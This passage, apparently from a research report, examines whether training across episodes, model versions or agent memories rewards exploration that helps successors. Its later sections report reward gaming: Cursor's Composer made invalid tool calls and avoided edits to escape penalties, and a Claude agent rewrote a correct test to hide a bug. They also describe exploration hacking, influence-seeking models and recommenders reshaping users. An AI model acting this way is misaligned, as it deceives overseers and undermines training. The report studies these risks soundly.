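In the first section's example, trying the risky option instead of the safe one in the first episode lowers expected reward by 0.2 in that episode and raises it by 0.15 in each of the two later episodes. The trial therefore raises J if 0.2 < 0.15(γ + γ²), which requires a γ above about 0.76.

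In Carlsmith's terms, each attempt at the maze is an intuitive episode, and the incentivized episode covers all the attempts together. An agent that explores because of this objective does so for its own later reward. Here the designer links the episodes on purpose, but training can also link them by mistake.

### Exploration from reward alone

Many training methods encourage exploration with random actions or a bonus for novelty. Rentschler and Roberts left these out of the agent's objective. They predicted that exploration would emerge anyway if tasks recurred, the agent had a memory, and training credited actions for rewards they led to in later episodes.

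They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to predict the value of each action from a log of recent actions, observations and rewards. The training data came from random actions. In tests, the agent took the action with the highest predicted value. One task was a three-armed bandit, where each episode was a single pull. The other was a small grid with holes in it, where reaching the goal in t steps earned a reward of 1/t. After each episode, the task changed with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n episodes on average.

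A score of 0 means an agent did no better than random choice, and 1 means it matched an oracle. With n = 30, a memory of 1,024 tokens (word-sized pieces of the log) and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent scored 0.704 on the bandit. Thompson sampling (the posterior sampling described in the previous section) scored 0.614. Rentschler and Roberts then removed the three conditions in turn.

| Setup | Bandit | Grid |
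|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Task lasts 10 episodes on average | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Task lasts 3 episodes on average | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Task lasts 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |
| No credit for later episodes | not reported | 0.408 |

The grid requires more memory because its episodes are longer. On the bandit, the 95 percent confidence intervals for 256 and 1,024 tokens overlap, so the shorter memory may not be better.

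They report that, surprisingly, the bandit agent still explored and did about as well after they removed credit for later episodes, so that training rewarded it only for the current pull.

Rentschler and Roberts call their explanation pseudo-Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling makes a random guess at each arm's value that fits the evidence so far, then picks the arm with the highest guess. With little evidence, the guesses vary widely, so every arm gets tried. The guesses vary less as results come in. A neural network would normally predict one average value per arm. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that this network's predictions also vary with incidental details of the log, so picking the arm with the highest prediction works much like Thompson sampling. In support, they show that the agent's choices at first varied a lot between runs with different random logs, and varied less as it gained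 experience. They acknowledge that the mechanism has no theoretical proof.

If they are right, this exploration is accidental in the first section's terms, since the agent only takes what looks best at that moment.

On the grid, removing the credit for later episodes lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408. A move's value there is harder to predict because it depends on many later steps. Rentschler and Roberts infer that pseudo-Thompson sampling becomes less accurate in such tasks, so the explicit credit helps. The remaining 0.408 may not all come from pseudo-Thompson sampling, because reaching the goal earns reward in the same episode. Even an agent trained only on the current episode therefore has a reason to search for the goal, and can then remember the way.

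### What total reward can't show

Rentschler and Roberts judge exploration mainly by total reward, reasoning that an agent that doesn't explore will get stuck with whatever it happened to find. High scores are reasonable evidence that an agent found and used information, but low scores are ambiguous. When the bandit changes after every pull, no strategy can beat random choice on average. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, also scored about zero in that condition (−0.066). An agent with almost no memory would score near zero even if it tried every arm, because it couldn't use the results. These two tests therefore show that the agent needed recurring tasks and memory to benefit from exploration, but not that it stopped exploring without them.

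Rentschler and Roberts also recorded where agents went in ten runs on one grid. In the first three episodes, the agents spent about 9 percent of their steps in holes and never reached the goal. From the eighth episode on, they were almost never in a hole and sometimes reached the goal. This is clear evidence that the agents learned, but weaker evidence that they explored broadly early on, since they spent 85 percent of their early steps on the starting square and the one below it. In some runs the agent never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by luck and then stopped exploring.

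### How training can teach agents not to explore

Training may not teach an agent to explore even when exploring would raise its total reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot chef in a new kitchen benefits from looking for the ingredients only if it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it finds them. Early in training it can do neither, so searching earns no reward and training doesn't reinforce it.

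The problem is worse when exploring lowers reward, as Norman and Clune (2023) show in *First-Explore, then Exploit*. In one of their tasks, an agent moves blindly around a grid with hidden rewards, each drawn uniformly from −4 to 2. A first visit to a reward location therefore gives an average reward of −1. A third of the locations have a positive reward, which averages 1, so an agent that returns to those and avoids the rest gains 1/3 per explored location in each later episode. Exploring therefore increases total reward only if more than three such episodes follow.

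An agent early in training isn't that reliable. Suppose it has nine episodes left but returns to the good locations only a quarter of the time. It then gains 9 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 0.75, less than the 1 it lost by exploring. Training therefore makes the agent explore less, and without exploration it gets no practice at using what it finds.

Norman and Clune found the same failure in a bandit task with 100 pulls. One safe arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The other arms averaged 0 across tasks, although the best of them usually gave more than 0.5. They trained RL², a standard meta-RL method, five times, and in four runs it learned to pull only the safe arm, for a total reward of 50. When the safe arm gave 0 instead, so that exploring no longer meant giving up reward on average, RL² explored and did well.

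Their remedy, First-Explore, trains two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The exploit policy tries to get as much reward as possible in one episode, using the record the explore policy left. Training reinforces the explore policy's behavior when the exploit policy then does better than before, regardless of the explore policy's own reward. Once both have learned, the designers pick the number of exploring episodes that gives the highest total reward. First-Explore earned 127.7 on the bandit, against an average of 56.1 for RL² and 123.3 for Thompson sampling. In a maze with hidden traps, RL² and another standard method learned to spin on the spot and scored 0. First-Explore scored 0.47, where at most 0.64 was possible.

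An earlier method, DREAM by Liu and colleagues, separated the two skills differently. During training, the agent that carries out the task receives each kitchen's ID number, so it can learn where the ingredients are without searching. A penalty on unnecessary information makes it discard details such as the color of the walls. The explorer then earns reward for each observation that helps recover the remaining information. In a test grid with a map of bus routes, DREAM learned to consult the map first, while two rival methods did no better than an agent that never explored.

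First-Explore's explore policy resembles the repaid participants in Nakawake and Kobayashi's experiment, except that it is trained entirely on another policy's score. Its designers trained it to gather information for that policy, however much of its own reward it loses. Norman and Clune warn that such an explorer also has no incentive to avoid harm. For example, a robot chef trying a new recipe might endanger people even if its ordinary reward penalizes this. Norman and Clune suggest adding a separate safety penalty.

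### Language models that learn from failed attempts

Language models often explore poorly without special training. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to learn which of two peers did delegated work better. Across 30 runs, they typically settled on one peer within a few rounds, sometimes the worse one, and never reconsidered. So a single agent can make the same mistake as the diners who gave up on the better restaurant.

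Jiang and colleagues applied meta-RL to this problem with a method called LaMer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on sequences of up to three attempts at the same task, with γ = 0.6. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what went wrong, and training rewarded the reflection according to the next attempt's result. The tasks included Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper and Webshop (a simulated online store). The table compares LaMer with the best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods.

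| | Ordinary: first attempt | Ordinary: within three | LaMer: first attempt | LaMer: within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

After losing their first MineSweeper game, the LaMer model won the second 40 percent of the time and the ordinary model 6 percent. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, LaMer also succeeded more often at two kinds of chore that neither model had trained on (81.0 versus 58.1 percent on one, and 50.2 versus 36.0 percent on the other).

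On MineSweeper and Webshop, the LaMer model did worse than the ordinary model on its first attempt, which is consistent with giving up early success to learn more. The objective can reward this. If a win counts as 1, LaMer's MineSweeper results score 0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080, or about 0.60, while the ordinary model's score about 0.54.

But the lower first-attempt scores may also reflect less practice at first attempts. To match the total amount of experience, Jiang and colleagues gave the ordinary model 24 separate attempts at each task per update and the LaMer model eight sequences of three attempts, so the LaMer model had only a third as many first attempts to learn from.

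An agent can improve between attempts without gathering hidden information. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, yet LaMer's success rate rose by 13.5 points over three attempts, probably because the model was learning from its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer produced more varied sequences of actions than ordinary training did. The untrained model's sequences were the most varied, but it rarely succeeded.

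Larger values of γ did not always help. MineSweeper success was highest at about 0.9, while 0.6 worked better for Sokoban and Webshop.

In one variation, the model could read only its reflections and not the full logs, and it won 80.5 percent of MineSweeper games within three attempts, up from 74.4 percent. Each new attempt started with only a short text from the past, and a separate run of the same model could start the same way. Training an agent to help its own next attempt may therefore produce behavior that also helps successors, without teaching it to value their success for its own sake.

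### Cheaper sacrifices and a more direct measure

Several methods from 2026 build on this approach. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies it to agents that search for information, which also reflect after each episode. *MAGE* (2026) changes the reward itself, paying the agent for its improvement over the previous episode. With two episodes, and ignoring discounting within each, the return that guides the agent's first-episode actions is

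R₁ + γ(R₂ − R₁) = (1 − γ)R₁ + γR₂.

At γ = 0.6, *MAGE* weights the first episode 0.4 and the second 0.6, whereas LaMer's objective weights them 1 and 0.6. An early sacrifice therefore lowers the objective much less under *MAGE*. In the example of the safe and risky options, a trial would lose 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and gain 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, so it would be just worth making. Under LaMer's objective, it would lose 0.2 for the same gain.

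In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack. They tested it on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind, neither of which it had trained on. The reward was the number of successes in three episodes, with no discount on later ones. By the third episode, the model solved 55 percent of mazes and 59 percent of Mastermind games, while a version trained on single episodes solved 45 and 21 percent.

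Lin and colleagues also counted how many new states, such as unvisited squares of a maze, each model reached in the second episode after failing the first. The untrained model reached 1.64 on average, the model trained on single episodes 4.11 and the meta-RL model 4.69. Training that gave no credit for later episodes accounted for about four-fifths of the increase. They don't report the uncertainty in these averages, so the rise from 4.11 to 4.69 is modest evidence that credit across episodes produced more exploration.

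After a failure, a new route may be an agent's best chance of succeeding in the current episode, so trying one doesn't necessarily mean giving up reward to learn. First episodes are better evidence of that tradeoff, since that is where an agent would make it. In larger models, Lin and colleagues found the biggest gains in the third episode and little gain, or in one case a drop, in the first. They consider this consistent with more information gathering early on, though it doesn't establish what the models were doing in those episodes.

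### When the next learner is a different agent

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, studied chains in which each generation of agents learns partly by watching the one before. They call the result cultural accumulation, by analogy with how human knowledge builds up over generations. Their tasks included discovering a hidden sequence of digits, finding goals on a grid in the right order, and planning a short route between cities that the agent couldn't fully see.

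In one version, all agents share the same fixed weights and differ only in memory. Each generation makes several attempts at a task. At first it can watch the best agent of the previous generation, but the demonstrations become less frequent and stop by the last attempt. In the other version, each generation is a complete training run that starts from random weights, and the demonstrations fade in the same way.

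Both kinds of chain outperformed a single learner with the same total experience. When agents learned the digit sequence through training, one handover was enough to beat a single run as long as five generations. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the long run settling too early on what it learned first. Resetting part of a single learner's network also helped, so some of the chain's advantage probably comes from starting afresh, though chains with resets did best.

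Each agent maximized its own reward, which didn't depend on what the next generation learned, so the predecessors didn't explore for their successors. In the version with fixed weights, the demonstrator couldn't see the successors watching it. It also passed on little of its exploration directly, because successors watched it repeat its final attempt, when it was using what it had found. The researchers chose which agent would demonstrate.

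Successors still had to explore on their own to improve on what they saw. In the digit task, agents that trained with a very accurate demonstrator later accumulated less, apparently because they relied on it too much. Demonstrators that were too random didn't help either, because agents didn't learn to use what they saw.

The results of such chains depend on what each generation passes on. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025), language models propose solutions to problems, and a shared memory keeps only the highest-ranked solutions that other models have verified. The models then train on this memory. It omits failures, even informative ones, so an agent trying to help its successors could do so only by succeeding. Written messages can also narrow exploration. In *Language and Experience* (2025), a message describing one winning strategy sometimes kept later generations from trying another.

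A chain can also do worse than a single learner. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, compared one agent that played eight lives with a chain of eight agents that each played one and left a 300-character note. After eight generations, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent after four lives. The single agent kept its full history, whereas the agents in the chain had to compress what came before into each note. In Cook and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, successors could watch a complete performance, and the long-lived learner had trouble improving further.

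Cook and colleagues suggest studying such chains with other incentives, including cooperative rewards. An agent whose reward included its successors' scores would have reason to spend more of its life exploring, as long as the next generation could see what it found.

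## Can training on deployment data reward helping later versions?

Cook and colleagues built their chains of learners on purpose, but companies also create such chains when they train a new version of an AI model on records of how people used the old one. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3.5 on web data that included text people had generated with GPT-3. Such training could reward a model for helping its successors even if nobody intends it to. Whether it does depends on which records the company keeps and which results it counts as good.

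### Scoring one version or a whole line

In the first section's worked example, a safe option always yields 0.5, and a risky one either always yields 1 (with probability 0.3) or always yields 0. Suppose a company deploys five successive versions of a model, and each makes this choice once. In a cautious line, every version takes the safe option. In an exploring line, the first version tries the risky option, and the other four learn the result through training. They then take the risky option if it yielded 1 and the safe option if it yielded 0.

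If the company scores each version by its own reward, the cautious first version expects 0.5 and the exploring one 0.3, so training discourages the trial. If the company scores whole lines, the cautious line earns 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, while the exploring line expects

0.3 + 4 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 2.9.

The exploring line is better only on average. It earns 5 in three cases out of ten and 2 in the other seven. A company that compared one line of each kind on a single task would pick the cautious line 70 percent of the time. To favor exploration reliably, the company would have to average over many tasks with different unknown options.

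Scoring only the newest version favors exploration more strongly. The first version's loss doesn't count, and the fifth version of the exploring line earns either 1 or 0.5, so it never does worse than the fifth version of the cautious line.

Scoring by line favors the exploring version whether it explored by accident or to inform its successors.

### What happens to failed trials

The calculation assumes that later versions learn from earlier failures as well as successes, but a common method discards the failures. Corrêa and colleagues gave the small language model Qwen3 4B 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains: Blocksworld (restacking blocks), Rovers (scheduling the work of Mars robots) and Sokoban. A program checked each plan, and the researchers fine-tuned the model only on traces with valid plans. They repeated the process with each new version, keeping the valid traces from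 every earlier generation.

After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many tasks as at the start in Blocksworld and Sokoban, and five times as many in Rovers. The researchers tested each version on the tasks that had supplied its training traces, so part of the gain may come from memorized solutions. But later versions also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the original model's plans had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

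If a version happened to solve a hard task, later versions could learn from the trace, but the earlier version's score didn't depend on how they used the trace.

Corrêa and colleagues prove that this procedure is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE changes the weights in the direction of the average, over all traces y, of

R(y) ∇ log π(y).

Here R(y) is the trace's reward, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction to change the weights to make the trace more likely. Fine-tuning on valid traces alone amounts to setting R to 1 for valid traces and 0 for the rest. A failed trace therefore adds nothing to the update, even if it contains useful information.

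In the example, suppose the company discards the trace if the first version tries the risky option and gets nothing. The second version then learns nothing from the failure and tries the same option, as do the remaining three. The line's expected total falls from 2.9 to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, below the cautious line's 2.5.

In practice, each version handles many tasks, so failures affect the next version indirectly. If every run that tries the risky option fails, only the safe runs remain in the training data, and the next version takes the safe option more often. But the data would look the same if no run had tried the risky option, so they don't show whether that option is bad or untested.

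Selecting among successes can also remove information. When several generations had solved the same task, Corrêa and colleagues kept only the trace with the shortest plan, and they report that keeping several traces per task made the results worse. The model has full information in these planning tasks. In a task with hidden information, keeping only the shortest plan could discard a run that took extra steps to gather information.

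Outside the laboratory, users often filter the outputs that later models train on. Corrêa and colleagues argue that people are more likely to share a model's output publicly if it is correct, and developers then collect that output from the web. Developers may not know what this filtering rewards. The researchers warn that it could work against safety training and that its biases could build up over generations of models.

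### When a model learns to use the filter

Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, retrains its Composer model on live use and can release a new version as often as every five hours. It turns users' responses into rewards, for example by checking whether they keep the model's edits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two ways the model exploited gaps in this process.

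Cursor originally excluded from training any interaction in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward. A question can gather useful information for the current task, but a model that stops making risky edits no longer produces evidence about which of them work.

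Other methods retain more of the information in a failure. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on users' follow-up messages by comparing its original answer with the answer it would have given after seeing the follow-up. A complaint about a bad answer can therefore improve the next version without anyone assigning a reward.

The same feedback may justify different changes in different situations, or may not reliably justify any lasting change, so *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tries to limit each change to the tasks that the feedback supports. Without such limits, one failed trial could make later versions avoid an option even on tasks where it would work.

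*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) extracts knowledge from logs of a model's use, trains it into the weights, and deploys the new version to collect more logs. According to the paper, better models should produce better logs, which contain more to learn from. But the action that gives the better result may not be the more informative one. In the example, the safe option gives the better result on the first turn but reveals nothing.

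These methods affect what later versions learn from a trial. That is different from rewarding the version that made it.

### Selecting agents by their descendants

Some systems select an agent partly for its descendants. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code and an archive that stores every agent produced so far. The system picks agents to modify further, favoring those with high scores and few children. Every agent keeps some chance of selection, so a weak one can still become the ancestor of a strong one. But an agent's score doesn't rise when its descendants succeed.

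*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, published in 2026, found that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. It therefore proposes a measure called clade metaproductivity, which combines the benchmark scores of all an agent's descendants. Its system uses estimates of this measure to decide which agents to develop. By such a measure, the exploring first version in the example would rank above the cautious one, because its successors have an expected reward of 0.65 each instead of 0.5.

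An agent can have strong descendants because it produced useful information or because its code is easy to improve, and the measure doesn't separate the two. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* reports that the system mainly changes the framework around the language model. The system is therefore a better example of selecting agents by lineage than of passing information through weights.

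### An early test of unintended incentives

Adding selection between models can change what training teaches, even when the reward stays the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the inputs it will later receive. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict.

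They distinguish three things one might mean by saying that a learner has an incentive:

- An incentive is **present** if a behavior would improve performance.
- It is **revealed** if the learner would learn the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience. Otherwise it is hidden.
- The learner **pursues** it if it actually behaves that way.

In the example with five versions, there is an incentive to try the risky option if later versions' rewards count as performance. Training that scores each version separately hides this incentive, but selecting among whole lines of versions can reveal it. Even then, a model may not learn to try the risky option if it lacks the capacity or experience.

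One of the tests is a prediction problem. At every step, the learner predicts two numbers that each average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes its current expected squared error. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, and so perfectly predictable. Raising the second prediction from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error. (The paper's introduction numbers the two the other way round.)

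In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, while cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers used a discount factor of 0, so the agent was supposed to consider only the current round and defect.

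With ordinary training, learners almost never sacrificed current performance in either test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, judged by their performance on the last step. With large populations, learners often made the sacrifice in both tests, particularly when T was small. The researchers had changed only the training method, not the rewards.

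### Why selection favored the sacrifice

This happens partly because selection acts over a longer period than a single update, so learners that cooperated earlier in the interval are in a better position on its last step. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over the last T steps. Learners then cooperated only if T was greater than 1.

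But population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1. Suppose all the learners cooperate, so each earns 0. A learner that switches to defecting earns 0.5 in the first round and −0.5 in the next, when it falls below the rest. The researchers suggest that selection was picking up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before and is benefiting from it.

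Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value, could fail the test without any population. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, even though its estimates ignored future rewards. An agent that mostly cooperates has a reasonable average reward for cooperating. If it switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and −0.5 after that, which lowers its average for defecting and leads it back to cooperation. Without particular starting conditions, including an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, the agent always learned to defect.

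These tests concern investment in future conditions, and gathering information is only one kind of investment. Cooperating in the game reveals nothing the agent can use later. A test of exploration would replace cooperation with a trial whose result the learner could use. If selection depended only on the last step, as it did here, a learner that explored early could gain the benefit without its initial loss affecting selection.

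### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. With N learners and N copies of the environment, each learner moves to another copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy. Selection compares learners with one another, so it no longer favors the one that cooperated.

In both small tests, swapping reduced the sacrifices to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. It worked less well with 10 learners and selection after every step, where up to 20 percent of choices were still cooperative. With Q-learning, no agent learned to cooperate most of the time.

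The researchers then simulated a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Recommending an article to one type of user made that type more interested in similar articles, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. The audience was therefore certain to change, and the experiment tested whether selection would increase that change. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only when the recommenders were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive.

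Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes. When the researchers used it without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. They think it doesn't suit this setting because the copies diverge, and a recommender that works for one audience may not work for another.

The effect of swapping on exploration would depend on where the information is stored. If an agent leaves a note in the environment, the next agent there benefits, as with cooperation. But if training has stored the lesson in the agent's weights, the agent keeps it after the swap. Swapping would then remove the advantage only if the lesson were useless in the other copies of the environment.

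### The span of time that training rewards

The safe-or-risky calculation and the experiments both depend on how long after an action its consequences can still affect training. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a separately published section of the report on scheming, Carlsmith limits the incentivized episode to consequences that occur and then affect an update to the weights. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no update can reflect consequences that occur more than six months after the action, and the actual span may be much shorter.

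*Scheming AIs* assumes that training on live use, which it calls online training, can continue throughout deployment. But continued training doesn't by itself lengthen the period that each reward covers. Composer gets feedback from users within about an hour of suggesting an edit, while a new version takes about five hours to produce. If only feedback on the edit counts, what the next version learns comes too late to affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and get feedback only every few hours or less often, which would lengthen the period.

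The span that training rewards can also be longer than the unit that seems natural. Language models learn by predicting the next token, but as Carlsmith understands it, training a standard transformer also rewards computation that helps predict later tokens.

Ordinary policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, can keep the span short even when the same policy acts repeatedly. In the game against one's past self, having cooperated last round adds 1 to the current reward whatever the agent does now. If the policy hasn't changed and each choice is an independent draw from it, this extra reward pushes toward cooperating and toward defecting in amounts that cancel out on average, leaving only the 0.5 advantage of defecting. Carlsmith isn't certain that this holds for every setup, and recommends checking the details of the training process and running experiments.

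Selection between models can extend the span over which behavior is rewarded. In one of Carlsmith's examples, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the developer keeps the agent that did best in the last game. This creates some selection pressure for sacrificing earlier games when that improves the last one. Trying several training methods and keeping the one that works best creates a similar pressure, though Carlsmith expects it to be weak compared with gradient descent.

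A developer can also reward an agent for a later benefit before it happens. Suppose a reviewer gives a coding agent a high score for testing an unfamiliar tool and reporting that it failed, because the reviewer expects this to help later versions. The reward arrives within the same task, so the episode is not extended under Carlsmith's definition, but training still favors a trial that helps later versions. The agent might also learn to write reports that look useful to the reviewer but aren't.

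Waiting to see whether successors benefit would avoid relying on the reviewer's prediction, but *Scheming AIs* warns that changing an old episode's reward can accidentally extend the episode. A model might learn to care about preventing any later change to its recorded reward, which would give it a reason to seek influence long after its task was over.

### What this means for language models

A language model's episode may cover more than one conversation. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward. If a developer gives one reward for the combined work of many runs, an early run that informs the others helps increase its own reward. If a model writes code and then gets a separate reward for checking it, the writing and the checking belong to different episodes, even within one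 conversation.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* predicts that selection will favor a pattern in a model's thinking to the extent that the resulting behavior causes the pattern to be selected. A tendency to inform successors could therefore spread if the successors that benefit are likely to share it, much as in Hamilton's rule. This is plausible in a line where each version is a fine-tuned copy of the last. If rival models benefit just as much from the record, the explorer bears the burden of exploring without gaining an advantage over them.

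A model could also give up reward without trying to help anyone. *Fitness-Seekers* describes a hypothetical "influence-seeker," which aims to keep affecting how the AI behaves in deployment and will accept a lower reward now if that makes it more likely to be selected. Such a model might explore if the company rewarded lines of models that explore, but it might equally withhold information. *Scheming AIs* discusses "exploration hacking," in which a model avoids showing a behavior so that training can't reinforce it. This would leave its successors with a less informative record.

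The evidence from language models is less direct than that from Krueger and colleagues' simple learners. Composer gained only by avoiding a penalty on its current task, and the filter in Corrêa and colleagues' experiment gave earlier versions no credit for what later versions learned.

A closer test would let a language model choose a trial that lowers its score in one deployment and could help only after the next weight update. Researchers could train some models by scoring each version separately and others by selecting whole lines of successive versions, then compare how often the models choose the trial. They would also need a control in which the trial lowers the score by the same amount but its result is useless to later versions. If models trained by selecting whole lines chose the trial more often only when its result was useful, training would have taught them to produce information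 for later versions. The test would not show whether they did so in order to help those versions.

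## Do language-model agents use notes and memory to inform later runs?

A language-model agent can also pass on what it finds without any change to its weights. One run saves text to a file or database, and a later run reads it before acting. This regularly informs later runs, but often only by accident, because the memory stores whatever the earlier run happened to do. To explore for a successor, an agent would have to accept a worse result in its own run so that it could store something more useful.

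### How one run's experience reaches the next

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared rules for what a memory should keep. One of the agents they tested, EHRAgent, answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing code. It uses its memory in four steps:

1. A question arrives, and the system retrieves the four most similar past questions, along with what the agent did on each.
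2. These records go into the prompt as examples, and the agent writes its code.
3. When the run ends, an evaluator decides whether to store the new question and the agent's solution.
4. From time to time, the system may delete records that runs rarely retrieve or that seem to lead to bad results.

Of the other two agents, AgentDriver plans a car's path and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on a computer network. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent got right under four storage rules.

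| Storage rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store runs that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run led to worse results than storing none. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output, even if that output was wrong. If the system then stores the new output too, the error can spread to further tasks.

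The researchers measured this error propagation by rerunning AgentDriver with the same retrieved tasks but with correct solutions in place of the stored ones. AgentDriver did worse with its own solutions from the start. The gap grew over time when the memory stored every run or only those a language model approved, but it gradually closed under the strictest storage rule.

That rule requires the correct answer, which a deployed agent often lacks. The version published at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, points out that the results of later tasks can be used to judge the quality of stored records without separate labeling. One deletion rule in the 2025 experiments similarly removed a record if the tasks it was retrieved for had gone badly on average. Combined with strict storage, it raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 percent. When a language model judged the results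 instead, the same rule lowered CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

This deletion rule credits a record for how later runs use it, but doesn't credit the run that produced it. It therefore gives an agent no reason to make a more informative trial.

### What a record does to later exploration

Storing only successful runs discards much of what agents learn by exploring. Under the strictest rule, only about 900 of EHRAgent's 2,392 runs were stored. *LIMBO* (2026), a system that decides before each task whether to add old sessions to the prompt, also keeps only successful sessions. Later agents may then repeat a failed attempt, as with the filtered training data in the previous section.

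However, a bare record of a failure can harm later runs. Xiong and colleagues' records contain only a task and what the agent did, and later runs receive them as examples to follow. A failed trial would probably help more if its record were marked as a failure. The survey *From Storage to Experience* describes methods that compare successful and failed runs to find where a strategy stops working.

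Notes written in words can also be too general, leading an agent to apply a lesson where it is wrong. In one example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 repaired ten outdated software tests and left a note to fix the test, not the read-only code. In a later session, the agent was given this note and a correct test that had exposed a faulty permission check. It noticed the bug but rewrote the test anyway. Without the note, the agent kept the failing test and reported the problem.

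A note may also contain too little. Liu found that a chain of agents passing 300-character notes learned more slowly than a single agent. On the tasks where this loss was largest, letting the writer of each note read the complete record of all earlier agents recovered 70 to 82 percent of it, with notes of the same length. For one model, the share of a task's hidden rules included in the notes rose from 24 to 47 percent.

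Telling agents to record evidence, revise the inherited note or list open questions made little difference. Longer notes did help, because they passed on more raw observations. In exploration, the meaning of a trial may become clear only several runs later, so if the first agent records only its conclusions, later agents lose puzzling results they could have used.

Some records help agents explore. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) had five language models search for the best candidate in simulated laboratory experiments with noisy readings. At each step, a model could test a new candidate or retest a promising one. Three models spent most of their budget on retests, apparently because they ran short of new candidates worth trying. When the researchers gave them a list of untried candidates, they ran fewer retests, and on real protein data two of them picked much better candidates.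 A note listing untested candidates can therefore help a later agent explore, whereas the EvoTest note in the first section contained an instruction to stop trying.

### How well do current models explore?

An agent that wants to help its successors must still recognize which trials are informative. By 2024, researchers had found that language models explore inefficiently, as Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*. Newer results vary widely with the model and the task.

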